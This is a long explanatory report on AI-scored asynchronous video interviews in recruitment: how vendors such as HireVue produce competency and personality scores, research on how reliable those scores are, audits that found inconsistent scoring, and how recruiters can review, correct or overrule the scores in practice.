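# Human override of automated personality scores in AI video recruitment

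## How AI-scored video interviews work and where recruiters come in

In an asynchronous video interview, the applicant opens a link and records answers to set questions on a phone or laptop, with no interviewer present. Someone at the company may watch the recording later. Vendors also sell software that scores these recordings, mostly to employers with far more applicants than their recruiters could talk to. Depending on the product, the score describes the applicant's personality, some behaviour the job requires, or overall fit with the job.

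Vendors usually say that a person makes the final decision, but that leaves open what recruiters can change and whether their changes help. Recruiters might be able to move a low-scored applicant up the list, change her score or hire her anyway, or they might never see her. Their changes help if the employer ends up with better or more fairly chosen staff than it would by following the scores. The evidence is patchy, and most of it comes from related cases such as competency scores, job tests and résumé screening, because nobody seems to have published a study that directly observes recruiters overriding personality scores from video interviews.

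### From invitation to offer

HireVue, a large American vendor, is a good example because it has described its process in some detail. Its *2025 Explainability Statement* reports over 1,100 customers and more than 40 million video interviews. Other vendors' products differ in the details.

Leila, a hypothetical applicant, wants a customer-service job at a retail chain. Before she hears from anyone, the retailer and HireVue's psychologists have analysed the job, picked the competencies that matter for it and chosen questions to bring out each one. The retailer has decided whether applicants may re-record an answer and whether recruiters will see numbers or only broad tiers. It may also have set a threshold score below which it rejects candidates or hides them from the recruiter. HireVue stresses in its 2026 *AI Readiness Guide* for corporate buyers that employers choose the thresholds, tier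 labels and pass/fail criteria and are responsible for them.

Leila gets her link and a consent statement. She can refuse AI scoring and have a recruiter rate her answers by hand on the same scale the software uses, but she accepts it. A typical HireVue assessment has four to six video questions and two or three short games, and takes 15 to 25 minutes.

Software then transcribes her speech, and a language model turns the transcript into a long list of numbers. A statistical model, which HireVue trained on experts' ratings of earlier interviews, converts those numbers into a score for each competency. HireVue says it analyses only her words, not her face, her tone of voice or the room behind her. If she says too little, or her microphone fails, she gets no automated score for that answer and a person has to review it.

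The recruiter and the hiring manager can now open a report that describes how Leila did on each competency and gives an overall result relative to everyone else who took the assessment for that job. Often this result is a tier, such as top, middle or bottom, and HireVue recommends that employers show the tiers and hide the numbers. The recruiter draws up a shortlist and, if there are hundreds of candidates, has good reason to start with those who have the highest results. The hiring manager interviews the people on the shortlist, and one of them gets an offer.

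### Personality, competency and suitability

Personality psychologists often describe people along five broad dimensions, known as the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity and a liking for new ideas, and conscientiousness covers being organised, careful and dependable. Extraversion means being outgoing and energetic, and agreeableness means being cooperative and considerate. Emotional stability means staying calm under stress, though many psychologists use its opposite, neuroticism, instead. Each dimension is a scale, and everyone falls somewhere along it.

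A personality score places an applicant on one of these scales. Leila might score at the 70th percentile for conscientiousness, meaning higher than 70% of a comparison group. The score is a claim about how she tends to behave, at work and elsewhere.

A competency score is narrower. It covers a behaviour the employer wants in the job, usually with a written standard. HireVue's scale for communication, for example, has five levels from novice to expert. A novice's message is disorganised and lacks a clear purpose, while an intermediate applicant's is reasonably organised, with a clear purpose and a logical sequence. HireVue has scales like this for 19 competencies, including adaptability and problem solving.

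A suitability score combines such scores into one rating of fit with the job. Employers can give some competencies more weight than others, which can matter a great deal. In an invented example, Leila scores 4 out of 5 on communication, 4 on customer service and 2 on adaptability, and the retailer counts adaptability double. Her overall score is (4 + 4 + 2 × 2) / 4 = 3.0. If the top tier starts at 3.5, she is in the middle tier. With a 4 on adaptability, she would have scored 4.0 overall and been near the front of the queue.

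The three kinds of score are easy to confuse, partly because one vendor may sell all of them. HireVue measures the Big Five with a game called Portrait, in which applicants respond to images and adjectives, while its video interviews produce competency scores. Researchers have also trained software to estimate the Big Five from recorded answers, and some vendors sell such scores.

A recruiter who doubts a competency score, such as one for communication, can replay the candidate's answer, compare it with the written standard and decide whether the message was well organised. A personality score, such as one for conscientiousness, is harder to check because no particular moment in a few minutes of video shows the trait. A recruiter who disagrees with the score has little evidence beyond her own impression. Findings about how people correct competency scores may therefore not apply to personality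 scores, even when both come from the same recording.

### What a recruiter can do about a score that is too low

Suppose Leila's 2 on adaptability is a mistake, and a trained interviewer would have given her a 4. She talked about taking over her uncle's market stall at a day's notice, and the model had learned from few answers like hers. HireVue acknowledges that critics could raise this worry about unusual candidates. It replies that human interviewers might have passed over such people too, that an applicant is unlikely to answer every question in a way that is both brilliant and very odd, and that the employer's staff can always watch the video or interview the person before deciding. The last reply is the strongest, but it only holds if staff actually do so.

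Reviewing here means that the recruiter opens the report, plays the recording and forms her own view of the answer. She can do this at any point after Leila submits her answers. A review changes nothing by itself, since the recruiter may agree with the 2. If her judgement changes the effect of the score, she has overridden it, which she can do in three ways.

The recruiter can reorder the list. Leila keeps her score of 2 and her place in the middle tier, but the recruiter considers her earlier, perhaps because her application mentions years of shop work. The recruiter can do this once there is a list and before the shortlist is full. Reordering matters most when recruiters stop reading partway down.

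The recruiter can correct the score by replacing the 2 with her own 4 or by getting the vendor to score the answer again. A 4 raises Leila's overall result from 3.0 to 4.0 and changes her tier, so colleagues who never watched the recording will also treat her differently. The correction needs to happen after scoring and before the shortlist. How much of this recruiters can do themselves depends on the product. HireVue customers can raise a concern about a scored interview, and the company's scientists review it and rescore it if necessary. HireVue says it never alters a score without speaking to the customer first.

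Or she can overrule the score by leaving the 2 unchanged and shortlisting Leila anyway. A recruiter also overrules the score when she rejects someone from the top tier. Overruling stays possible for longer than the other acts, because the hiring manager can still go against the score after the live interview, until the offer is made. In principle, an employer could reopen a rejection if Leila complained, though by then the job may no longer be open.

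A score threshold can prevent recruiters from reviewing some applicants at all. If the retailer automatically rejects everyone below 3.2, Leila is rejected before any recruiter sees her name. A hiring manager may notice that a score was too high when meeting the applicant, but scores that are too low go unchecked unless the employer arranges a review.

### From faces to transcripts to conversations

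HireVue's software used to analyse applicants' faces as well as their answers. On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, complained about this to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. According to its case page, *In re HireVue*, EPIC accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices. HireVue denied using facial recognition, yet it told customers that it analysed facial expressions, which it said made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. EPIC also objected that applicants could not see their scores or meaningfully challenge them. A recruiter would probably also have struggled to check whether the software had scored a facial expression correctly.

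HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this the following January. The company gave its reasons in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional body. Its internal research had found that language analysis had improved so much that analyzing faces added little. Kevin Parker, then the chief executive, also said that with so much public unease about AI, facial analysis "wasn't worth the concern". The complaint may also have contributed to the decision.

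EPIC (2021) pointed out that HireVue would still analyse speech and intonation after dropping facial analysis, and the company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told SHRM that pauses and tone remained small factors in the model. By October 2025 HireVue said it based its interview scores on the transcript alone. In principle this makes review easier, because the recruiter can hear or read everything that went into the score.

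Newer products hold a conversation with the candidate. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, from July 2026, covers systems that do this by chat, voice or video. Some ask follow-up questions, rephrase a question that confused the applicant or switch languages mid-interview. Employers have adopted them fastest for frontline, campus and early-career jobs, where a single campaign can draw thousands of applicants. HireVue also sells one, and its English-proficiency score accounts for fluency and pronunciation.

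Conversational interviews are harder for recruiters to compare because two applicants may get different follow-up questions. The systems also produce written summaries, and SHRM warns that hiring managers may treat these as decisions, though they are only meant to inform them. A fluent paragraph about why Leila struggles with change could be harder to dispute than a score of 2.

### How common these interviews are

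The most recent figures come from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, including AI voice interviews. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (November 2026) reports that Greenhouse polled 1,347 people who recruit or hire in five countries, including the United States and Germany, and that 52% said they already used structured AI interviews. The share among employers in general is probably lower. In SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026*, only 46% of organisations expected to use AI anywhere in human resources this year. Greenhouse's figure also covers more than recorded video, and it does not show how many employers score personality.

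Greenhouse's May survey, *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), reports that 63% of 1,200 American job seekers said an AI had interviewed them, up 13 percentage points in six months. Of those who completed such an interview, 28% moved on to the next round, 13% were formally rejected, and 51% never heard back. Those who never heard back had no way of knowing whether a recruiter or anyone else had watched their answers.

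## How an interview becomes a personality score, and how accurate it is

The software turns a few minutes of Leila talking into numbers. It can't observe her conscientiousness, so it uses those numbers to estimate the rating that a human judge would have given her, or that she would have given herself. A recruiter who is thinking of overriding a score needs to know how accurate this estimate is, which varies a lot with the trait, the interview questions and the software.

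### From recording to number

The best-documented system is an academic one, described in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021), that scores the Big Five from recorded mock interviews. The researchers transcribed each recording with a speech-to-text program and counted words, long words, common phrases, and words in about 70 categories such as anxiety or agreement. They measured pitch, loudness, speech rate and several aspects of voice quality from the audio. They also measured head position and 19 facial movements, such as the pull of the mouth in a smile, from the video.

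A statistical model then needs a weight for each measurement. Hickman and colleagues used a weighted sum:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Each x is a measurement, such as the share of long words, and each b is its weight. Training finds the weights that bring the sums closest to ratings people have already given, with a penalty for large weights. Without the penalty, a model with many measurements and only a few hundred interviews would fit coincidences in the data.

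Suppose the average conscientiousness rating is 5.0 on a seven-point scale and the model uses only three measurements, each in standard deviations from the average applicant. The weights are +0.20 for the number of words, +0.15 for long words and −0.10 for words of agreement such as "yes" and "OK". Leila talks a little more than average (+0.5), uses few long words (−1.0) and says "yes" and "OK" a lot (+1.5). Her score is 5.0 + 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 4.8. These numbers are invented, but all three conscientiousness models trained on interviewers' ratings used these measurements, and their weights had the same signs.

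Commercial software may use the transcript alone, as HireVue's now does. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared professional recruiters with an unnamed transcript-only tool that most Fortune 100 companies use. The tool scores competencies rather than personality. It relies on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, which the vendor trained on more than 125,000 rated interviews. RoBERTa converts a whole passage into numbers that depend on context, so two applicants who describe the same behaviour in different words can get similar numbers.

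The newest systems use a large language model to produce the score directly. The model receives a definition of the trait and the applicant's answers, then returns a number, often with a written justification. *EMMR* (Hu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. One set of models describes the applicant's face and voice in words ("occasional light smiles", for example), and another model reads those descriptions along with the transcript and gives a score from 1.0 to 5.0. Such a system may not need any training on rated interviews. A recruiter can challenge the written justification, but even a plausible one doesn't prove how the model reached the score.

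### Why observers' ratings made better training data

Hickman and colleagues had 1,073 usable mock interviews, 324 from online workers and 749 from students. At least three people with some training watched each interview and rated the speaker's personality. Most speakers also filled in a personality questionnaire about themselves. The researchers trained one set of models to predict the observers' ratings and another to predict the self-reports, then tested both on interviews not used for training.

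The models trained on observers' ratings did much better than those trained on self-reports. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with the observers' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the models trained on self-reports, the average correlation with the self-reports was 0.12. When the researchers applied the models to interviews with different questions, the correlations fell to 0.37 for the observer-trained models and below 0.10 for the others. The small drop for the observer-trained models is encouraging for vendors, because some let employers write their own questions.

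The likely explanation is that observers and software work from the same evidence. An observer who calls Leila outgoing has only seen and heard her on screen, and the software can measure much of that. When Leila rates herself, she draws on years of private thoughts and on behaviour the camera never recorded, and she may also flatter herself. Self-ratings and observers' ratings often disagree. In these samples, the correlation between them averaged 0.33 for extraversion and only 0.09 for conscientiousness.

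So a personality score from the better kind of model estimates the impression Leila would make on strangers who watched her video. That impression may contain real information about her. But an employer who reads the score as "how careful she will be at work" is assuming that the impression predicts how she will work, which the study didn't test.

The study's closest measure to job performance was school grades. In one student sample, the software's five trait scores together explained about 6% of the differences in high-school grades and had no reliable relationship with college grades. SIOP, the professional society of American workplace psychologists, points out in its summary of the research that the study used mock interviews, mostly with students, and measured neither job performance nor bias. It advises employers to be cautious.

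One fair comparison for the 0.40 figure is a single human rater, since that is roughly what an employer would otherwise have. By the researchers' measure, the reliability of one rater's scores averaged 0.46 among the online workers and 0.27 in one of the student samples. The software beat this benchmark for extraversion in every sample, came close for conscientiousness, and fell short for emotional stability.

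The scores for different traits also overlapped. When the models scored interviews with new questions, their scores for two different traits had an average correlation of about 0.30, nearly as high as the 0.37 correlation between the software's and the observers' scores for the same trait. An applicant who comes across well probably scores higher on several traits at once, so a recruiter who sees five separate scores may think she has more independent evidence than she does.

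### The same applicant on another day

Ninety-nine other students answered the same questions twice, about two weeks apart on average. If the software measured something stable, each student should have received similar scores both times. For the models trained on observers' ratings, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.50. Scores from personality questionnaires are much more stable, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 over six years in an older study that Hickman and colleagues cite.

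A harder test used one model to score the first interview and a model from a different training sample to score the second. This matters because applicants have no say in which training data a vendor collected. The table shows average correlations for the models that learned from observers.

| Trait | Software and observers | Same model, two occasions | Different models, two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
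| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Extraversion scores do well by this test, perhaps because the trait shows in behavior that is easy to measure. All three extraversion models produced higher scores for students who talked more, louder and faster, and whose smiles came and went. Emotional stability scores are close to worthless by the same test, because the scores from two models that supposedly measured the trait barely agreed when the student came back on another day.

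Part of the inconsistency comes from the applicants, who tell a different story or are less nervous the second time. Human interviewers' ratings also change a lot between occasions. But Leila gets only one interview and one score, so the inconsistency still matters for her.

### What this means for one applicant

Suppose a vendor reports extraversion on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the scores have a reliability of 0.70, the best average in the table. The standard error of measurement describes how far a single score typically lies from the average the same person would get over many interviews:

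15 × √(1 − 0.70) ≈ 8.2 points

If Leila scores 100, her long-run average could easily be 92 or 108. Comparing two applicants is worse, because both scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is:

8.2 × √2 ≈ 11.6 points

Another applicant, Omar, scores 105. His five-point lead over Leila is less than half the standard error. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that Omar's long-run average is higher than Leila's is about 64%. The gap would have to reach about 23 points to pass the usual 95% test, or about 29 points at a reliability of 0.50, the average across the five traits.

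A recruiter who moves Leila above Omar for a sensible reason therefore loses very little information. But a threshold of 103 would reject Leila and keep Omar because of a difference that might well reverse next week. Tiers hide the false precision of the scores, but an equally unreliable difference can still decide which tier an applicant near the edge falls into.

The calculation covers only random error. If the software consistently marks down everyone who uses short words, its reliability will still look excellent.

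### Newer models and newer data

In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) recorded 646 Americans applying for an invented management traineeship. They used HEXACO, a six-trait personality model that resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. Four of the six interview questions each targeted one trait. For conscientiousness, applicants had to think of times when their work or workspace was disorganised and say how typical that was of them.

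At least three personality psychologists with nine hours of training rated each applicant's traits. Their ratings on the targeted questions had reliabilities of 0.65 to 0.82. At least two professional recruiters rated each applicant on four competencies and overall interview performance, with reliabilities of only 0.32 to 0.46. Both groups used scales that described the behaviour at each level.

This casts doubt on the idea that recruiters can easily check a competency score against a written standard, since two recruiters may well read the standard differently. The kind of score may not be the main reason for the gap, though, because the psychologists had long training for the task and more of them rated each applicant. The recruiters' ratings of the four competencies were also so closely correlated that they seem to reflect one general impression of the applicant.

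Zhang and colleagues then tested more than two dozen automated systems against the psychologists' ratings, measuring average squared error on the five-point scale (lower is better). The best system that used only the transcript scored 0.125, and the best that combined text, sound and picture scored 0.123. Both scores mean a typical error of about a third of a point. Adding the face and voice to a good text model barely improved accuracy, which supports HireVue's stated reason for dropping facial analysis.

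An error of a third of a point is less impressive than it sounds, because the psychologists' ratings didn't vary much and software can get a low error by giving everyone roughly the average. Two of the image-based models had identical errors on all four traits, which suggests they did roughly this. If so, guessing the average scores about 0.21 on the error measure, and the best systems cut that by around 40%.

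Hu and colleagues compared nine systems using the same interviews. One video model had the second-lowest squared error, but its scores had a correlation of 0.02 with the human ratings, so it would be useless for ranking applicants. An employer who asks a vendor about accuracy should ask for the correlation as well as the error.

The accuracy of Hu and colleagues' own system depended heavily on the interview. On an earlier set of 685 mock applications with four questions per trait, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83 for extraversion and 0.74 for conscientiousness, far above the figures from 2021. On Zhang's interviews, with one targeted question per trait, the correlations ranged from 0.29 for honesty-humility to 0.60 for conscientiousness, and extraversion fell to 0.35. The datasets differ in other ways too, but Hu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the system having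 less information, which seems right. Removing the transcript more than doubled the squared error on both datasets, while removing the video did much less harm.

General-purpose language models did badly without examples. GPT-4 had a squared error of 0.64 in Zhang's test, probably about three times the error from guessing the average. *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs* (Shan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same error for GPT-5 on the same interviews. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. Some of this error may also be harmless, because scoring everyone too high by the same amount doesn't change their order, but it would matter if the employer had set a fixed threshold.

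Shan and colleagues gave three small language models five human-rated answers from a different set of interviews before asking for each score, and the squared error of the models' averaged scores fell from 0.41 to 0.23. When the two sets were swapped, with examples from Zhang's interviews and applicants from the earlier set, the error fell only from 0.20 to 0.17.

The three models also disagreed with one another. Calculated as it would be for three human raters, the reliability of a single model's score ranged from 0.27 to 0.68 across traits on Zhang's interviews and from 0.50 to 0.83 on the earlier set. An applicant's score can therefore depend on which language model the vendor licensed, and a recruiter cannot see this in the report.

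Older methods can be much less accurate. In a University of Cape Town master's dissertation, *Examining Personality Assessment in Asynchronous Video Interviews (AVIs)*, Cronje (2025) compared human HEXACO ratings of 161 mock candidates with those of a program that counts keywords. The correlations ranged from 0.05 for agreeableness and openness to 0.21 for honesty-humility, and only those for honesty-humility and conscientiousness were statistically significant. The program also gave nearly everyone about 3 out of 5, with standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.10, compared with around 0.5 for the human raters.

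Cronje puts some weight on a higher correlation, 0.29, found by pooling all six traits, and suggests that such software might be useful for general screening. This seems too generous. Both the people and the program gave higher average marks for conscientiousness than for emotionality. Pooling the traits counts that pattern as agreement, but the pattern doesn't help anyone choose between two candidates.

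The human ratings in this comparison were also weak. Fifteen raters each scored about ten candidates, so most candidates apparently had only one rater. For the ten candidates whom everyone rated, the average of all 15 raters' honesty-humility scores had a reliability of 0.67, which implies only about 0.12 for a single rater. No software could agree closely with ratings that noisy. The study provides decent evidence against keyword counting but little evidence about current language models.

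### When irrelevant details move the score

Low reliability often has no visible cause. Another way to test a system is to change something that shouldn't matter and score the applicant again.

In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German public broadcaster, tested Retorio, a Munich company's software that scored the Big Five personality traits from video. Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf in the background each changed the scores. A human interviewer might react to these things too, but would find it hard to justify giving an applicant a lower conscientiousness score for wearing glasses. A system that uses only the transcript can't be affected by how the applicant or the room looks, but it can still go wrong if the speech-to-text program mistranscribes accented speech or a bad microphone cuts out half a sentence.

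Irrelevant details can affect the scores of text-based tools too. In *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict personality from résumés and LinkedIn profiles, using material from 94 graduate students in New York. Following a standard textbook, they took a reliability of 0.90 as the bare minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals, and 0.95 as desirable. None of the video models that Hickman and colleagues trained reached 0.90 for any trait.

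Crystal's scores changed with the file format. For dominance, the correlation between scores from a PDF and from the plain text of the same résumé was 0.82. A few students' scores for "steadiness" roughly doubled or halved. Humantic AI's scores changed little with the file format but a lot when the résumé included a LinkedIn address. Its extraversion scores with and without the address were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, although the researchers had to run the two versions about four months apart.

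The auditors concluded that when Humantic AI found a LinkedIn address and an email address in the same document, it probably linked them permanently and took information from LinkedIn. From then on, any document with that email address would get the same personality score, even a résumé that was otherwise blank. An employer who uploaded a batch of résumés would have had no reason to suspect this.

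Neither product scored video interviews, the students were a narrow group, and the audit ended in 2021, so the numbers don't apply to the software that would score Leila. But a vendor or a large employer could use the same method to test that software, by scoring the same interview twice with a different microphone, transcription program or background and checking whether the result changes.

### What a recruiter could notice

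Some errors are easy to find from the recording. If Leila said she "aided" customers and the transcript reads "hated", a recruiter who can compare the transcript with the recording will spot the error in seconds. The recruiter can also tell if the sound cut out or Leila misunderstood the question. If the system writes a justification, the recruiter can check whether Leila said what it attributes to her.

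Other errors come from details that a recruiter can notice without knowing how they affect the score. She can see the bookshelf without knowing that it added points, or hear Leila say "yes" and "OK" without knowing that those words lower Leila's score. To find out, someone would have to change the detail and run the software again, or get the model's weights from the vendor.

Other errors can't be detected from a single recording. A recruiter with one interview can't see how much the score would change on another day or with another model. She also can't tell whether the software marks down people with a certain accent or background, which only shows up when someone compares many applicants. To learn whether a high conscientiousness score predicts good work in this job, the employer has to follow up the people it hired, and ideally some of those it would have rejected.

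Even a careful review has a weakness when the model learned from observers' ratings, because the recruiter is an observer too. A recruiter watching Leila's video may find her a bit careless because she uses short words and often says "yes" and "OK". The model learned to link the same habits with carelessness from the people who rated its training interviews. If the recruiter is reacting to those habits, her agreement with the score adds little evidence that it is right.

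## What recruiters can change in the software, and what they do in practice

A recruiter may never watch Leila's video, and one who does may agree with the score for the wrong reasons. Whether a recruiter watches it depends on what the software lets her do, where Leila appears on the list and how many other people applied. Vendors' documents show what the firms say their products allow. Evidence of what recruiters do comes mainly from interviews with them and a few outside tests, and little of it concerns personality scores.

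### What each control changes

In its readiness guide, HireVue says that when a strong candidate scores unexpectedly low, recruiters can go back to the original answers, the other assessment results and the application.

Recruiters may also be able to read an explanation of each competency rating. In a product overview, HireVue describes a feature called Interview Insights, which explains the ratings using behaviours picked out from the transcript. HireVue's own models produce the score, but the explanation comes from a separate model, Anthropic's general-purpose language model Claude Sonnet. It could still help a recruiter find the passage about the market stall.

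Sorting the list reorders it, and a filter can also take people out of view, but both leave the scores alone.

Changing the weights is more powerful, because it recalculates every applicant's overall score. With adaptability counted double, Leila's 4, 4 and 2 came to 3.0, below the retailer's threshold of 3.2. With equal weights she would get (4 + 4 + 2) / 3 ≈ 3.3 and pass. But someone with 2 for communication, 3 for customer service and 4 for adaptability would fall from 3.25 to 3.0 and fail. HireVue says that customers can ask for new weights at review meetings, usually held every quarter or every year, and that it keeps the same scoring model for everyone in one round of hiring. So a recruiter who thinks the weights are wrong probably can't change them in time to help Leila.

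Recruiters can also rate answers themselves, and HireVue recommends that employers turn on its five-star rating guidelines for this. But the process HireVue describes for correcting an automated score is still to have its own scientists rescore the answer. A recruiter's rating of 4 may therefore appear beside an automated score of 2 without replacing it.

HireVue gives recruiters little encouragement to object to a score. An undated help page for its older "classic" platform offers three explanations for a disagreement between a recruiter and the score. The model may be better at predicting than people, which HireVue says is the case for most disagreements. The model may also have made a mistake, or the candidate may have given a very unusual answer, perhaps one full of industry jargon that a recruiter would understand better. The page has no figures on how often the recruiter turned out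 to be right.

Vervoe, which sells online job assessments, handled human ratings differently. In *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) quote a recruitment manager who said that when he marked an answer by hand, the software changed its own evaluation to match his. It also kept learning from the marks that he and the hiring managers gave. This corrects the automated score, but the software could also learn the manager's mistakes and apply them to later applicants.

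Some products have let recruiters overrule a score but not correct it. In January and February 2026, the British campaign group Privacy International tried out two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Both score how well a CV matches the job, and Talenteria also conducts and scores AI video interviews. According to Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published that July, a recruiter on Talenteria could watch the recording, read the transcript and move a candidate to the Accept or Reject folder by hand, but couldn't edit the CV or interview score. A colleague who later took over the vacancy might find a low scorer in the Accept folder and assume it was a mistake.

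Talenteria (2026) replied that recruiters can now override the CV match score with their own scores. It didn't say whether they can override the interview score, only that they can review the recording, transcript, summary and scoring output before deciding.

| Control | Kind of override | What happens to the automated score |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the recording or read the transcript | None, until the recruiter acts on it | Stays the same |
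| Sort or filter the list | Reorders; a filter can also hide people | Stays the same |
| Change the weights | Corrects the overall score for everyone | Competency scores stay, overall scores change |
| Move the threshold | Changes the pass mark for everyone | Stays the same |
| Add a human rating | Corrects if it replaces the score; otherwise gives grounds for overruling | Changed to the human mark in Vervoe; may stay in HireVue |
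| Ask for a new score | Corrects, if the vendor agrees | Changes if HireVue's scientists rescore the interview |
| Move the candidate to another stage | Overrules, if it goes against the score | Stayed on record in Talenteria |

### Who is at the top of the list

HireVue sorts candidates into tiers and ranks them, which it describes as "highlighting the most promising candidates". Unless the recruiter changes the order, she starts with the highest-ranked candidates, who least need her help to advance.

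Employers can also let the software act on the ranking. On HireVue's classic platform, the score is a percentile that compares each applicant with the others who applied for the position. By default, the software colours the bottom third red, the middle third yellow and the top third green, but employers can change the size and number of the bands. HireVue says that customers often set up automated actions to advance or reject applicants by score, in line with these colours. With the default bands, about a third of applicants are red however good they are. If 1,000 people apply and the employer automatically rejects the red band, the software rejects about 330 of them before a recruiter has opened any recordings.

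Even without automatic rejection, a recruiter who opens only the green recordings can't correct mistakes in the red band. Suppose the software wrongly puts 30 good applicants in red and 30 weak ones in green. A careful recruiter could catch all 30 weak applicants, but she would still miss all 30 good ones because she never opens their recordings.

HireVue suggests finding such people by following up on anyone who did exceptionally well on the games but badly in the interview. This seems sensible, but it works only if the assessment includes games and somebody looks for the mismatch.

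Thresholds can also fail in a way recruiters wouldn't expect, because the software may score the same CV differently for identical vacancies. In tests described in its *Technical Annex* (2026), Privacy International signed up as a small London employer and created ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. For each role, it sent the same CV to all ten vacancies. On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV received scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10.

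The testers then set a threshold of 6, below which Talenteria should have moved applicants to the Reject folder. All the technologist applications scored below 6, but only two ended up there. Both had scored 2.83, yet other applications with the same score stayed out of the folder. Three legal officer applications, including one that had scored 7, did not go into any folder. Privacy International suspects a technical fault. A recruiter would have had to go through the list to discover that the Reject folder did not hold everyone below 6.

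The testers also gave the same scripted answers in 16 AI video interviews, and scores for the legal officer role ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. With a threshold of 5.5, the same applicant would have passed on one attempt and been rejected on another. Some of the variation may come from glitches, because the AI interviewer sometimes repeated a question or waited for the candidate to prompt it. These were small tests on free trials, and Talenteria says it has since updated its language models, scoring and interview software. The scores measured fit with the job, so the tests don't show how much a personality score would have varied.

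Talenteria also offers "knockout questions", which disqualify anyone whose short answer the software rates as unsatisfactory. Privacy International asked applicants which programming languages they knew and gave the software a list of five as the expected answer. An applicant who named Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL got one star out of four, because Java and C# were missing. A technical recruiter would probably have seen that this person could program. Talenteria replied that knockout questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence or the right to work in a country. That use is reasonable, but Privacy International found no such guidance on the page where it set up the question.

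### How long it takes to watch everyone

Employers could avoid these problems by having someone watch every recording. Suppose 1,000 people apply and each gives five answers of two minutes:

1,000 × 5 × 2 = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours

One recruiter would need more than four 40-hour weeks to watch 1,000 ten-minute interviews, without stopping to rate anyone or write a note. Watching at double speed would take 83 hours. Reading transcripts would take longer, about 97 hours, if applicants speak 140 words a minute and the recruiter reads 240. Watching only the top 100 at normal speed takes 17 hours, which helps explain why recruiters stop there.

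Recruiters can feasibly review every recording when there are fewer applicants. The manager who used Vervoe mentioned a vacancy for which 41 people had completed the test. If each recording took ten minutes, he could have watched them all in about seven hours.

Conversational AI interviews take longer. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviewer talks to candidates for 30 to 40 minutes. A thousand of these interviews would last 500 to 667 hours. In one experiment, no recruiter had to assess more than 266 candidates, which the researchers considered few enough to evaluate every application in detail. Watching 266 interviews in full would still take at least 133 hours.

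The recruiters almost certainly didn't do this. For each candidate, micro1 gives recruiters a rating for each skill, an overall score from 0 to 100, and a link to the video and transcript. Aka and colleagues remark in passing that recruiters mostly don't use the link. Two of the four authors work at micro1, so they are in a good position to know, but they don't give a figure.

HireVue, however, says on its classic help page that most customers review videos. The two statements may be compatible, since the products differ and an employer that watches only its 20 finalists' videos could fairly say that it reviews videos.

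### What recruiters say they do

Li and colleagues interviewed 26 people and analysed the interviews with the 15 who had the most experience with AI hiring software. They held these interviews between June and September 2020. Seven of the 15 talked mainly about assessment software, which included tests, games and recorded interviews, and the other eight about software that searches for candidates. The more people a company was hiring for the same job, the less its recruiters took part in evaluating candidates.

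An HR analyst whose company used games to select interns told the researchers that it rarely reviewed candidates in the bottom tier. The president of a company with fewer applicants said her team looked at almost everyone's answers in the part of the assessment that covered skills, personality and presentation, "unless it was a very, very low score". Her account is more directly about personality scoring than most of the evidence.

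The manager who used Vervoe chose his threshold after seeing how many people had finished the test and how their scores were spread. He wanted the ranking to keep saving him time, so his threshold depended at least partly on how many applications he could handle. A candidate who fell below it might have passed with the same score in a quieter month. A consultant with a background in workplace psychology objected to any hard threshold and said employers should treat the scores as supplementary information.

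Some recruiters worked around the software. One technical recruiter found that excellent candidates refused to take his company's assessment, so he used an override that let him ask the questions himself. He did this for one candidate who became "the best hire I made". However, there was no score to overrule in this case, and people are more likely to remember exceptions that worked out.

Another recruiter often reordered the results from AI search tools, or avoided their suggestions by building her own searches. She had done well with people who met only 75% or 80% of the requirements on paper, and she complained that vendors were removing the manual search options. She was finding candidates rather than assessing them, but hers is one of the few first-hand accounts of a recruiter routinely reordering a list.

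The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *Key findings* list several uses of automated scoring, including predicting personality types from the language, tone and content of video interviews.

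Employers generally told the regulator, the ICO, that their hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that it often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores and answers of low scorers. In its case study, a manager trained to review everyone concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. He clicks the button himself, but his judgement seems to add little to the red scores. The ICO doesn't say how many managers work like this, or whether they treat personality scores differently from other kinds.

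### Feeling in control

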